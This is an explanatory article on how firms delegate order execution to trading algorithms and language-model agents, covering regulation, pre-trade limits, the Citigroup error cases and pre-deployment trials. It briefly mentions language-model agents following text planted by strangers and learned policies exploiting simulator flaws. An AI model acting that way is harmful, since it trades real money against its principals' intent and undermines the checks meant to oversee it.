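# How humans delegate execution authority to automated trading agents

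## What is handed over when software executes trades

Automated execution is the use of software to place, change and cancel orders on financial markets without a person confirming each one. Funds, banks and brokers have relied on it for decades, and some brokers now offer it to private customers. Whoever sets up the software gives it execution authority, which is permission to do this with live orders that commit real money. A trading agent is software that can send orders and also decides at least part of them (timing, size, price or venue). Most trading agents decide only how to carry out a trade, after someone else has decided what to buy or sell.

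### One order from decision to fill

Suppose a fund manager decides to buy 500,000 shares of a stock trading at $40.00, a purchase of about $20 million. The order enters the firm's order management system, which runs compliance checks and can merge it with orders from the firm's other funds. The merged order then moves to an execution management system, where it can go to several brokers and to more than one algorithm at each (Beason and Wahal, 2020, *Trading Algorithms*). A trader at the fund chooses the brokers and algorithms.

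The trader can't buy all 500,000 shares at once, because sellers rarely offer that many near the current price, and taking every share on offer drives up the price of the rest. The usual remedy, according to Rosenthal's *Performance Metrics for Algorithmic Traders* (2012), is to split the order into smaller ones spread over time. Rosenthal adds that handling so many orders is cumbersome, so the trader uses an execution algorithm. The Bank for International Settlements' report on currency markets, *FX execution algorithms contribute to market functioning but bring new challenges* (2020), defines one as a program that buys or sells a predefined amount according to a user's instructions. The full order for 500,000 shares is called the parent order, and the smaller ones are child orders. Staff at the US securities regulator, the SEC (2014), distinguish these algorithms from high-frequency trading,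 in which firms trade at extreme speed, mostly for their own account.

The broker's automatic checks, called pre-trade controls, can block any child order. An order that clears them goes to a trading venue. SEC staff list three sorts of venue for US stocks: exchanges, alternative trading systems, and market makers that deal off-exchange. The venue matches the child order with a seller and reports the fill. The algorithm then calculates how many shares remain and sends the next order, or cancels one that has found no seller and tries another price.

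Beason and Wahal's sample covers 961 clients of a large provider of trading algorithms from 2012 to 2016. Those clients' 2.3 million parent orders produced 300 million child submissions, about 130 for each parent. The average parent was worth less than $300,000, so a $20 million order would probably generate many more. No trader could sensibly approve each submission, but a trader can decide, before the first child order goes out, which choices to keep.

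| Decision | A person keeps it by | A person gives it away by |
|---|---|---|
| What to trade | Naming the stock, the side and the 500,000 shares | Letting the agent pick the stock and the amount |
| When | Fixing a start and an end time | Letting the agent wait for a good moment |
| How fast | Fixing the number of shares per interval | Letting the agent speed up and slow down |
| At what price | Setting a limit, say $40.30 | Leaving the limit blank |
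| Where | Naming the venues | Letting the broker's software choose among them |
| When to stop | Canceling the remainder personally | Letting a rule or the agent end the order |

Most of these decisions can be shared. A trader who sets a $40.30 limit decides the highest acceptable price and lets the algorithm trade at any price below it. In the example, the manager chooses the stock, and the trader sets the limit and the end time and leaves the rest to the algorithm.

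### What the order cost

Traders judge the result by implementation shortfall, the difference between the price at the moment of the decision and the average price obtained, including costs. André Perold introduced the measure in 1988 as a comparison between a real portfolio and a paper one. Firms now commonly use the form given in Hasbrouck (2015), which is the trade price minus a benchmark price for a buy order and the reverse for a sell order. This version omits commissions, delay and the cost of shares never bought, though firms sometimes tabulate those separately.

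Say the algorithm buys 200,000 shares at $40.02, another 200,000 at $40.06 and the last 100,000 at $40.14. The average price is $40.06, so the shortfall against the $40.00 decision price is 6 cents a share:

500,000 × ($40.06 − $40.00) = $30,000

A commission of half a cent a share adds $2,500. The total is $32,500, or 16.25 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the $20 million.

That total mixes the effects of several people's decisions. If the stock had already reached $40.01 when the order arrived at the broker, one of the six cents came from delay inside the fund. The broker usually doesn't know when the manager decided to trade, so it measures from the price on arrival and would report five cents. If the trader had canceled the last 100,000 shares, the average price would have improved to $40.04. But if the stock then closed at $41.00, the fund would have missed a gain of $100,000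 on those shares, and Hasbrouck's version would leave that out. A trader whose pay depends on that version therefore has a reason to stop early.

Rosenthal proposed using the child orders to separate luck from skill in execution, market timing and scheduling, and estimated that such metrics could save 4 basis points a trade, or $8,000 on this order.

### Three kinds of agent

The simplest agents follow a schedule. A time-weighted algorithm divides the parent order evenly over time. For an order of 500,000 shares, it would buy about 6,410 in each of the 78 five-minute intervals in a six-and-a-half-hour US trading day. A volume-weighted algorithm divides the order in proportion to expected market volume. If *Q* is the parent order, *v* the expected volume in an interval and *V* the expected volume for the whole period, the algorithm buys *Q* × *v*/*V* shares in that interval. If the first half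 hour normally accounts for 12 percent of the day's volume, it buys 60,000 shares in that half hour. The trader can work out the plan beforehand, but it is harder to predict the prices, or how a volume-weighted plan will perform on a day when trading is very different from the historical pattern. Other traders may spot a regular pattern and buy ahead of it, so brokers often randomize sizes and times, which makes the trades slightly less predictable for their own clients.

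A learned execution policy replaces the schedule with a function that developers fit to data. The function takes inputs such as the shares left to buy, the time left, and the orders waiting in the market, and it outputs the next child order. Developers often fit it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many sequences of orders in simulation and adjusts itself toward those that score well, for instance those with a low shortfall. A person still gives the parent order, but the pace and price of the child orders become harder to predict because nobody wrote the rule that produces them. The policy's behavior is hardest to predict in conditions that the training data barely covered, and retraining can change that behavior. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's securities markets regulator, warns that a series of small recalibrations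 can accumulate into a material change that nobody has tested.

Language-model agents, which brokers and firms began connecting to live accounts in 2025 and 2026, can take over the top row of the table as well. They connect a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind AI chatbots, to a broker's order system. A customer might ask for a portfolio of companies that gain from cheaper copper and leave the agent to read the news, choose the stocks and send the orders. The agent may pass a large order to an ordinary execution algorithm, so two agents work in a chain. With a language-model agent, the trade itself becomes hard to predict. The model's output is usually partly random, so the same request can lead to different orders on different runs. Small changes in the customer's wording can also change the orders, as can anything the agent reads along the way, including text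 that a stranger planted to influence it. The company that supplies the model may also replace it with a newer version, which may respond differently to the same request.

Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a law firm's summary of the ESMA briefing, reports that firms should consider whether their trading signals come from deterministic or non-deterministic technology when they design pre-trade controls. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, which is very useful for reconstructing a failure afterwards. It is much less useful for predicting one, because a learned policy can be perfectly repeatable and still behave in ways its owners did not expect when market conditions are unfamiliar.

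### Levels of automation

An agent's sophistication doesn't determine how much authority it has. A simple time-weighted schedule can run unattended all day, while a firm can limit a language model to giving advice. In a widely used framework for describing this difference, the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000) split a task into four functions (acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and argued that designers can automate each to a different degree. They described these degrees on a ten-level scale, shown here with a trading example for each level.

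| Level | What the software does | Trading example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | A trader dictates every order to a broker by phone |
| 2 | Offers all the options | A screen lists every algorithm available for the 500,000 shares |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shortlists three algorithms with cost estimates |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends a volume-weighted schedule |
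| 5 | Acts if a person approves | An agent drafts an order and sends it once the customer confirms |
| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes in time | An agent displays an order for 60 seconds, then sends it |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | An algorithm sends child orders and shows the trader every fill |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | An agent trades overnight; the customer has to open the log to see what it did |
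| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its own logic calls for it | An agent messages the customer only about trades it classes as important |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to people | An agent picks and executes trades, and nobody can intervene |

At level 5, a human approves each order. From level 7 upward, the agent has standing permission to trade within its mandate (the written and coded limits on what it may do) without asking each time. Different parts of an arrangement usually sit at different levels. In the example, choosing the stock is at level 1 and sending the child orders is at level 7.

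The scale also has a known weakness. Its single dimension implies that more automation always means less human control. But a trader may have more control over a level 7 algorithm with a tight price limit and a working stop button than a customer has over a level 5 agent when approving forty orders a day without reading them.

### Who is involved, and when the law calls it algorithmic

The order has passed through a fund manager, a trader, a broker and a trading venue, and often through software from an outside vendor. Each firm has a supervisor who is responsible for its trading, and a regulator enforces the rules.

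Four sets of rules and guidance recur below. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and trading venues, defines algorithmic trading and sets the basic duties of firms that engage in it. Its technical standard RTS 6, formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), specifies how those firms must organize, test and control their algorithms. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) adopted the US Market Access Rule, which requires brokers with direct access to a market to maintain risk controls over the orders they send or let customers send. ESMA's briefing of February 2026 gives national regulators non-binding advice on applying the EU rules.

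The American rule applies to market access, whether a person or a program produced the order, so it has little need for a definition of algorithmic trading. The EU's special duties apply only to algorithmic trading, so their scope depends on the definition. Under MiFID II, trading is algorithmic when a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders "with limited or no human intervention". These parameters include whether to start the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission. The PRA Rulebook, which applies to British banks, has the same wording. The definition excludes systems that only route orders, confirm them or process completed trades.

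ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if an algorithm determined any parameter of the order for a purpose other than routing or post-trade processing. This holds even where a person authorizes each order before it goes out, so a firm can't avoid the rules by arguing that such approval makes human intervention more than limited. Trading falls outside the definition only when people determine all the parameters.

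The briefing is non-binding, but binding law supports this reading. Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017) treats human intervention as limited or absent wherever an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders "according to pre-determined parameters". That phrase fits a schedule better than a language model, whose choices nobody set out in advance, so a firm might argue that the article does not cover language models. ESMA would probably reject that argument, because it defines an algorithm as computerized instructions or rules that autonomously determine one or more parameters of an order.

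Trading isn't algorithmic if a language model's output serves only as advice, such as that a stock looks cheap, and people then decide the quantity, price and timing and execute by hand. It becomes algorithmic when the model proposes an order, such as 500,000 shares at a limit of $40.30, and the fund manager clicks to accept it. The classification is less clear when the manager copies the model's figures into an order form by hand. ESMA's examples of determining order parameters include machine-learning strategies that influence trading decisions without taking part in execution, which suggests that the copied order counts too, but the briefing doesn't cover the case directly.

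The legal threshold for algorithmic trading falls around level 4 or 5 on the ten-level scale, well below anything most people would call autonomous. The 500,000-share order meets it regardless of who chose the stock, because ESMA lists the automated slicing of large orders as algorithmic trading by itself. According to the briefing, professional trading without algorithms is now the exception.

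## Setting the limits within which an agent may trade

The trader in the example could describe the algorithm's mandate in one sentence: buy up to 500,000 shares of this stock today, pay no more than $40.30, and stay below a tenth of the market's volume. Software can enforce that mandate only after someone has turned each part into a number and a comparison. Before an order leaves the firm, a program checks, among other things, that the stock is on the permitted list, that the price is no higher than $40.30, and that the order would not bring total purchases above 500,000 shares. If any check fails, the program blocks the order. Some of these checks are so standard that FIX, a messaging format widely used for sending orders, has code numbers for them. In the FIX Trading Community's *ValueCheckTypeCodeSet*, 1 means a check on price, 2 on the order's value, and 3 on its quantity.

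The settings below are illustrative.

| Limit | Setting for the example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted instruments | This stock, buy orders only | A wrong ticker, or a sale instead of a purchase | The right stock in the wrong amount |
| Maximum order value | $100,000 per child order | A single order far too large in dollars | Many small orders that add up to a huge one |
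| Maximum order volume | 2,500 shares per child order | An extra zero, even if a failed price feed leaves the order's value unknown | A modest number of very expensive shares |
| Price collar | Within 2 percent of the last price | A bid of $400 instead of $40 | A run of orders that each push the price up a little |
| Participation rate | 10 percent of market volume | Buying faster than the market can absorb | A burst of panic trading, which lets the agent speed up at a bad moment |
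| Position and credit limits | $20.15 million in total | A loop of small purchases | A loop that buys and sells in turn, so the position stays small |
| Message rate | 50 messages a second | A flood of orders and cancellations | One enormous order |
| Repeated execution | 20,000 child orders, then a halt until a person re-enables the strategy | A strategy stuck in a loop | Any losses before the count runs out |

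These settings have to work together. At $100,000 each, 20,000 child orders would total $2 billion, a hundred times the intended purchase, yet each would pass the value and volume checks. Only the $20.15 million limit on the total (500,000 shares at $40.30) prevents this. ESMA therefore considers value and volume limits on child orders alone inadequate. It expects firms to check the parent order, each child order and the running total of the child orders, in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop.

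Price collars have a similar gap. If each order may go 2 percent above the last price, and the agent's own purchases set that last price, ten orders in a row could raise it by about 22 percent. A fixed ceiling, such as $40.30, limits how far the agent's orders can raise the price in total.

These checks all concern the size, price and speed of trading, so an order can pass every one and still be a foolish purchase. That matters little when a scheduled algorithm trades a stock that a person has already chosen. When a language-model agent chooses the stock, however, the list of permitted instruments and the cap on each position may be the only limits on a bad choice.

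### How large a position can grow

When an agent malfunctions and keeps buying, a simple product gives the approximate size of the position it builds:

position ≈ order rate × order value × time to stop

An agent that places 20 orders a second, each for $10,000, buys $200,000 of stock every second. That is $12 million in one minute and $540 million in 45 minutes, about as long as the trading firm Knight Capital took to stop its faulty software in 2012. This calculation assumes that every order fills and that all are in the same direction. The loss depends on how far the price moves against the position, and each basis point of that move costs 0.01% of the position's value.

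| | Stop after 1 minute | Stop after 45 minutes | $5 million position cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | $12 million | $540 million | $5 million |
| Loss per basis point | $1,200 | $54,000 | $500 |
| Loss on a 1 percent move | $120,000 | $5.4 million | $50,000 |

The agent reaches the cap after 25 seconds, and the position then stops growing even if nobody has noticed the fault. This is also why firms set very small caps during a live pilot.

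A cap works this well only if it counts orders when the agent sends them. If it counts only filled orders, and orders take 30 seconds to fill, the count reaches $5 million after 55 seconds. By then the agent has sent $11 million of orders.

A position cap also doesn't stop a loop that alternates between buying and selling, because the agent's position stays close to zero. If trading costs are 2 basis points, the agent loses $2 on each $10,000 order. At 20 orders a second, it loses $108,000 in 45 minutes. A limit on total turnover or on repeated execution would stop the loop.

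### What the rules require

Article 15 of RTS 6, headed *Pre-trade controls on order entry*, makes most of the limits in the first table compulsory for firms that trade algorithmically. Firms must have price collars, maximum order values, maximum order volumes and message limits for all financial instruments. The collars must apply both to individual orders and over a period of time, and every order counts toward the limits as soon as the firm sends it. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch the strategy off until a designated employee re-enables it.

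The article also requires firms to set market and credit limits that reflect their capital, strategy, risk tolerance and experience, and to adjust them as prices and liquidity change. Firms must automatically block orders from a trader who doesn't have permission to trade the instrument. Its list of controls doesn't include a participation rate. *Pre-trade controls on order entry*, an entry in Better Regulation's legal database, records no known changes to the EU text since January 2018. ESMA's 2026 briefing relies on the same provisions.

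The American Market Access Rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), is less specific about methods. It requires a broker to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, for each customer and for the broker as a whole. The controls must also reject orders with an inappropriate price or size and orders that look like duplicates. Other controls must keep out unauthorized users and block trading in securities that a customer may not trade. The broker must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify the system annually.

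That rule may soon change slightly. Morrison Foerster's *SEC proposes landmark rollback of core regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the SEC's June 2026 plan to rescind another rule, Rule 611, includes conforming amendments to Rule 15c3-5. The 2011 text of Rule 15c3-5 mentions Rule 611 only in an exemption for brokers that route orders on behalf of exchanges, so the amendments probably won't change the limits.

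Neither rule specifies numbers, so a firm could comply on paper by setting a maximum order value so high that no order ever reaches it. Much of ESMA's guidance is meant to prevent this. ESMA expects firms to document how they calibrate each limit, using quantitative data, and to consider the instruments, the venues, the type of trading and the firm's risk tolerance. Firms should also count how often each limit triggers and use those counts when they revise it. A firm that omits one of the compulsory controls should justify the omission in its annual self-assessment.

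### Hard blocks, soft warnings and who may change them

A hard block stops an order, and the trader can't override it. A soft block, or soft warning, interrupts the order but lets the trader continue after reading the warning. ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft ones, set at lower thresholds so the warning comes first. For the $20 million purchase, a firm might warn at $25 million and block at $50 million.

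ESMA does not count a control as a hard block if the trader or the trading desk can override it, and it treats slicing a blocked order into smaller pieces to get under the limit as a way around the block. The trading, risk management and compliance functions should set the limits together, and any change should involve risk management and compliance. Firms may let traders set soft limits if they train them to do so.

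Article 15 allows a firm to send an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorize it.

The American rule requires the broker to keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control". A broker may pass some regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but it must keep the credit, capital and erroneous-order checks. A customer therefore cannot raise the limits that protect the broker's capital.

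Separation also has technical advantages, because a check inside the agent may use the same faulty data as the agent or contain the same bug. An instruction to a language model to spend no more than $10,000 is weaker still, because the model may misread it, lose track of it or follow a planted message that contradicts it. An ordinary program between the model and the market can check each order against the $10,000 limit, whatever the model has written. ESMA recommends hard-coding limits within an algorithm where possible, which is useful against a trader who wants to exceed them but less useful against a fault in the algorithm itself. Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, the law firm's advice to trading firms, recommends enforcing limits at the internal gateway, through which orders leave the firm.

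Separate checks can fail too, as the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup's London trading arm shows. In January 2021 the business asked its technology team to switch off some checks in the router that sends orders to exchanges, because another system already performed them. Because of a software bug, the change also disabled the router's checks on duplicate child orders, price and volume. Four months later the router began sending orders for one stock at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed the abnormal orders at 14:27. Citigroup's staff stopped them at 14:45 or shortly before, after the system had generated 1,066,493 child orders. The firm's monitoring staff had received no alert, because the check that would have produced one was disabled. ESMA expects firms to test their controls before deployment, after a major change to the software that runs them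 and after any incident that suggests they may not be working.

Trading venues must also apply their own price collars and value and volume limits under the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Pre-trade and post-trade controls*. The European Securities and Markets Authority tells firms not to rely on these controls alone, since a venue doesn't know what a firm meant to trade.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

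A year after the runaway orders, a trader at the same Citigroup firm mistyped an order, which tested nearly every control described above. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the order almost minute by minute.

On a bank holiday in Britain, the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of the exposure from a client's request to sell futures on a world stock index. The tool that traders could use to build such a basket was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the order directly into the order management system. The screen had one field for the dollar value and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 stock orders worth $444 billion.

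The trader checked the total in a field that relied on an outside price feed, which was down. The system substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000. That looked like the expected figure, and the trader clicked to continue. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. One soft warning was meant to catch this mistake by triggering on any basket above $100 million. But it also needed the missing price data, so it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("wave notional" is the basket's total value), and it was at the bottom of the list. The trader overrode all the soft warnings at once. A final confirmation box showed the value of the remaining orders,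 about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader enters it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stop part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The algorithmic trading system rejects more on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| The volume-weighted algorithm starts work on the rest | 284 | $189 billion |
| Checks during trading suspend most of these orders | 242 | $163 billion |
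| Orders remain active until the trader cancels | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm worked as designed, spreading the sales over the rest of the day. This kept most of the basket from being sold, but the algorithm still sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries in about 14 minutes. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was down just over 4 percent from its previous close.

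The staff responsible for catching such errors did not report this one in time. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. While the market fell, that desk phoned other trading desks and checked newswires to find out why. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team did not send a warning email until 09:31. By then the trader had found the mistake. At 09:07 the firm's risk system had shown a growing short position of $800 million, where the trader expected a long position of about $1.1 billion. After several attempts, the trader canceled the order at 09:10:30.

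Citigroup lost $48 million, about 3.4 percent of what it sold. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million. Both fines include a 30 percent discount for settling. Without it, they would have totalled about £88 million.

The London desk had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket, which would have stopped all of this. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013. The London desk also lacked a hard limit on an order's size relative to the stock's average daily volume. Citigroup already applied such a limit, set at 95 percent, to orders that bypassed its algorithms, and the FCA found that it would have blocked every order in the basket. The hard limit on each stock order was $2 billion, more than 30 times the value of the intended basket.

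Within two weeks Citigroup had added a $4 billion hard limit on baskets and the 95 percent volume limit, and had cut the limit per stock order to $250 million. The basket limit alone would still let through a $580 million basket, ten times the intended size, so catching that smaller mistake would depend on the other limits and the soft warnings. *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, concludes that regulators now expect hard blocks on the basket's value, each stock's value, the share of daily volume and price. The case also influenced EU guidance. ESMA's advice on pre-trade controls came out of a 2024 review that followed up the Nordic flash crash of 2022, which happened on the same morning as Citigroup's error.

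### The cost of tight limits

Limits that loose can be dangerous, but limits set just above a firm's normal trading also stop good orders, and the delay can be expensive. If a false block holds up the last 100,000 shares of the example order while the price rises five cents, the fund pays $5,000 more.

A less visible drawback of soft warnings is that most of them can be false alarms. Suppose a desk enters 10,000 orders a month, one of which contains a serious mistake, and a soft limit flags that order along with 2 percent of the good ones. The desk sees about 200 false warnings for each real one, so a trader who dismisses every warning without reading it is almost always right.

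In November 2020, a software release at Citigroup mistakenly applied price limits to baskets that the firm was trading for itself, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's notice. The trader closed a pop-up warning and later explained that traders saw it frequently because of problems with data and price limits. The mistaken limits slowed the trade, and the firm suffered a minor loss. The firm's auditors had reported that August that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

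A correct block can also do damage if staff resubmit only part of the trade. In May 2018 a Citigroup client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required a purchase and a matching sale at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders for exceeding its limit of €20 million. Citigroup's staff noticed only the rejected purchase. They split it in two and got an order for 2 million shares into the closing auction, with no price limit and no matching sale. The purchase pushed up the closing price. The price fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

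Firms also loosen limits for good reasons and then forget about them. One of Citigroup's checks suspended trading in a stock if its price moved 5 percent after the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made such moves common. Nobody reviewed the threshold until after the 2022 incident, in which the check suspended only eight orders. An expiry date on the change would have forced a review.

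The process for approving limit changes also matters. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum order value in a system that quotes prices to clients, including 31 increases, without the approval that the firm's policy required. They did not know they needed it. Elsewhere in the firm, auditors found that technology staff had still not implemented one limit change six months after it was requested. Delays that long give traders a strong reason to look for a way around the official process.

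Better-designed warnings can reduce careless clicking. ESMA recommends soft warnings that take some effort to dismiss, for instance by making the trader re-enter the order's details. Those details need to be ones that would reveal a mistake. If the Citigroup trader had been asked to confirm the number of units, the trader would probably have typed 58 million again. If asked for the basket's total value in dollars, the trader would have typed the same number, but the software could have compared it with the order's actual value of $444 billion.

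## The trials an agent passes before it trades alone

An agent can stay within every limit and still trade badly. Firms therefore put a new agent through a series of trials, each closer to real trading than the last, before they let it trade alone.

Suppose a broker has trained an execution policy and wants it to replace the volume-weighted algorithm for orders like the 500,000-share purchase. The table shows a typical sequence of trials. The thresholds and signatories are examples, since firms choose their own.

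| Trial | What goes in | What the broker measures | Moves on if | Who signs | Goes back if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Two years of recorded prices and orders | Shortfall against the old algorithm | It saves 1 basis point on data its developers held back | Head of research | The saving disappears on that data |
| Market simulator | Artificial traders, including a staged crash | Effect on prices, breaches of limits | It breaches nothing and stops on command | Risk manager | It chases a price that its own orders raised |
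| Conformance test | Test messages on the exchange's test system | Handling of fills, cancellations and rejections | Every required case passes | Head of technology | Any case fails |
| Paper trading | Live prices, simulated orders | Crashes, late data, odd orders | It runs for 20 days without an unexplained order | Head of the trading desk | Nobody can explain an order |
| Shadow mode | Real parent orders, which the old algorithm executes | Differences between the two sets of child orders | Traders understand the differences | Head of the trading desk | It proposes an order that a trader would have stopped |
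| Limited live pilot | Real parent orders up to $100,000 | Actual fills, shortfall and rejections | Costs match the forecast | The person senior management has designated | It hits a hard limit or costs far exceed the forecast |
| Increase in size | Larger real orders, in steps | Cost at each size | Costs match the forecast at each step | The same person, with risk management | Costs rise faster than the forecast |

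### From recorded prices to real money

In a backtest, software replays past market data and the policy chooses its child orders using only the data available at each moment. The developers hold some data back for a final check, because a policy can fit the quirks of the data used to tune it. But recorded prices can't react to the policy. If it buys 50,000 shares at 10:00, the price at 10:01 is the same as if it had bought none.

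A market simulator adds artificial traders that react to the agent's orders. Developers can also stage events that are rare in historical data, such as a crash or a failed price feed. The results are only as realistic as the artificial traders. A policy trained in one simulator may have learned to profit from that simulator's flaws, so testing it in a different one is more informative.

The conformance test checks the agent's connection to the exchange, but not whether its trades make money. Suppose the policy orders 500 shares and the exchange reports that 300 have been bought. The policy should now seek 200 more, but faulty software might misread the message and order another 500.

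Paper trading uses live prices, so it can reveal faults that tests on clean historical data miss, such as a program that slows down after three days or fails when one price arrives late. It is much less reliable for estimating profit.

In shadow mode, the policy receives the broker's real parent orders but can't send any orders itself. If the old algorithm buys 60,000 shares in the first half hour and the policy proposes 90,000, traders can ask the developers why. They can also see how the policy handles complications, such as a client cancelling half an order at noon. They can't see what the 90,000 shares would have cost. The trial becomes live trading if traders start copying the policy's proposals into real orders.

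The live pilot provides the first direct evidence of the policy's trading costs. The broker can assign small orders at random to the old and new algorithms, so that neither gets all the easy ones. The comparison needs more orders when costs vary more from one order to the next.

Success with small orders doesn't guarantee success with large ones. By a common rule of thumb, an order's effect on the price grows with the square root of its size. A $20 million order is 200 times as large as a $100,000 one, so if the small order moves the price against the buyer by 1 basis point, the large one would move it by about 14 (the square root of 200), which costs about $28,000. Brokers therefore raise the size in steps and compare each step with a forecast. If costs jump at $2 million, the policy goes back to smaller orders while its developers find out why.

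### Why paper trading flatters an agent

Suppose the highest price any buyer offers for the stock is $40.00, and the cheapest seller wants $40.01. The policy places an order to buy 500 shares at $40.00. Other buyers already have orders for 8,000 shares at that price, and the exchange fills the earliest orders at each price first. Over the next minute, sellers sell 3,000 shares at $40.00. Then the price rises, and the cheapest seller wants $40.06.

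A simple paper account records a purchase of 500 shares at $40.00 because shares traded at that price. On the exchange, all 3,000 shares would have gone to buyers ahead of the policy in the queue, and it would have bought nothing. To get its 500 shares, it would now have to pay $40.06 a share, which is $30 more in total, or 15 basis points.

If the price had fallen instead, the real order would probably have filled, because sellers would have had to work through the whole queue at $40.00 before trading at a lower price. If the price is equally likely to rise or fall by five cents, the paper account buys in both cases and on average breaks even against the later price. The real order fills only when the price is about to fall, and loses five cents a share each time. Traders call this adverse selection, and it is worse when the sellers know something the buyer doesn't.

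Large orders create a different error. Suppose sellers offer 2,000 shares at $40.01, 3,000 at $40.02 and 5,000 at $40.03, and the policy orders 10,000 shares for immediate purchase. A crude paper account fills the whole order at $40.01. On the exchange, the order would fill at an average of $40.023 and cost $130 more. The paper purchase also leaves all 10,000 shares on offer, so the policy can "buy" them again a second later.

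Delays and rejections also make real trading results worse than paper results. A language-model agent may take 20 seconds to read the news and write an order, but the paper account may fill that order at the price when the agent started reading. A real broker may also reject an order because it breaches a price collar, the exchange has halted the stock, or no shares are available to borrow for a short sale.

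Developers can make the simulation stricter. One method fills a buy order only after the stock trades below the order's limit, which would have prevented the false fill at $40.00. But it also misses some fills that would have happened, so the results are too pessimistic for orders that wait at their limit price. Another method subtracts an assumed trading cost from every result, and the firm can replace the assumption with measured costs once the live pilot provides them.

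### What EU law requires

Articles 5 to 8 of RTS 6, in a chapter headed *Resilience of Trading Systems*, specify what a firm must establish before an algorithm goes live and mostly leave the method to the firm. They don't mention backtests, paper trading or shadow mode.

Under Article 5, a firm must have a clear method for developing and testing its algorithms before it deploys or substantially updates one. The method must ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways, follows the rules of each venue, and doesn't contribute to disorderly trading. The algorithm must also keep working in stressed markets, and the firm must be able to switch it off in those conditions if necessary. A person designated by senior management must authorize the deployment. That requirement doesn't apply to algorithms that never lead to an order.

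Article 6 requires a firm to run the conformance test before it deploys or materially updates an algorithm, and again when the venue materially changes its own systems. The test must verify that the algorithm interacts as intended with the venue's matching logic (its rules for pairing buyers with sellers) and processes the venue's data adequately. Firms that reach the market through another firm's direct access must run similar tests with that provider.

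Article 7 requires firms to test for unintended behavior, disorderly trading and performance under stress in an environment separate from live trading. A vendor or venue may supply that environment, but the firm remains fully responsible for the testing. The separation is inadequate if the paper and live accounts differ only in a login key, because one wrong setting can then send test orders to the market. To run the agent in shadow mode, a firm can copy real parent orders and live prices into the test environment and give the agent no route to the order gateway.

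Article 8 in effect requires every agent to start with something like a limited pilot. Before deployment, the firm must set limits on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions, and the number of venues. The article doesn't specify figures for these limits or when a firm may raise them.

A system that passed its trials can still fail after a later change, so Article 11 requires a designated person to review any material change to the live trading environment beforehand, in more depth for bigger changes. When the firm changes what its systems do, it must also tell its compliance and risk management functions and the traders in charge of the algorithm. Article 5 requires a record of what each material change was, when it happened, and who made and approved it. In January 2021, a router change at Citigroup accidentally disabled several checks, which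 shows why a firm should test the whole system after changing one part.

RTS 6 doesn't define a material change, but ESMA's briefing proposes including any modification that may alter an algorithm's behavior, risk profile or compliance. For example, it suggests retesting after a firm changes how the algorithm sets prices or quantities, moves it into a new asset class, alters its kill switch, replaces a data supplier or retrains a machine-learning component.

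The briefing also covers stress tests of capacity. A firm's systems should be able to process twice the highest volume of the previous six months, so a firm whose busiest day had 3 million messages should test with 6 million. ESMA accepts that doubling the number of complete trades is harder to test, because each trade runs from order creation to post-trade processing. For that test, it asks for reasonable assurance.

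Neither these articles nor the briefing sets a minimum length for any trial, so an EU firm could choose five days or 100 instead of the 20 in the table. ESMA reports that the scope, frequency and intensity of testing vary significantly across the industry, and it expects more from firms with highly complex algorithms.

### What changes with a language model

Backtests are much weaker evidence for a language-model agent, because the model's training text may describe what happened after the test date. If a firm asks a model trained on text from 2025 which bank shares to hold in February 2023, the model may well avoid Silicon Valley Bank, which failed that March, and this will look like skill in the backtest. Replacing company names with codes helps only partly, because the model may recognize a company from its figures.

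A cleaner method is to test only on the period after the model's training data ends. If the data ends in June and the model is released in November, that leaves about five months. Paper trading and shadow mode avoid the problem because they use live prices, which can't be in the training data. Firms therefore have good reason to rely less on the backtest and more on these later trials.

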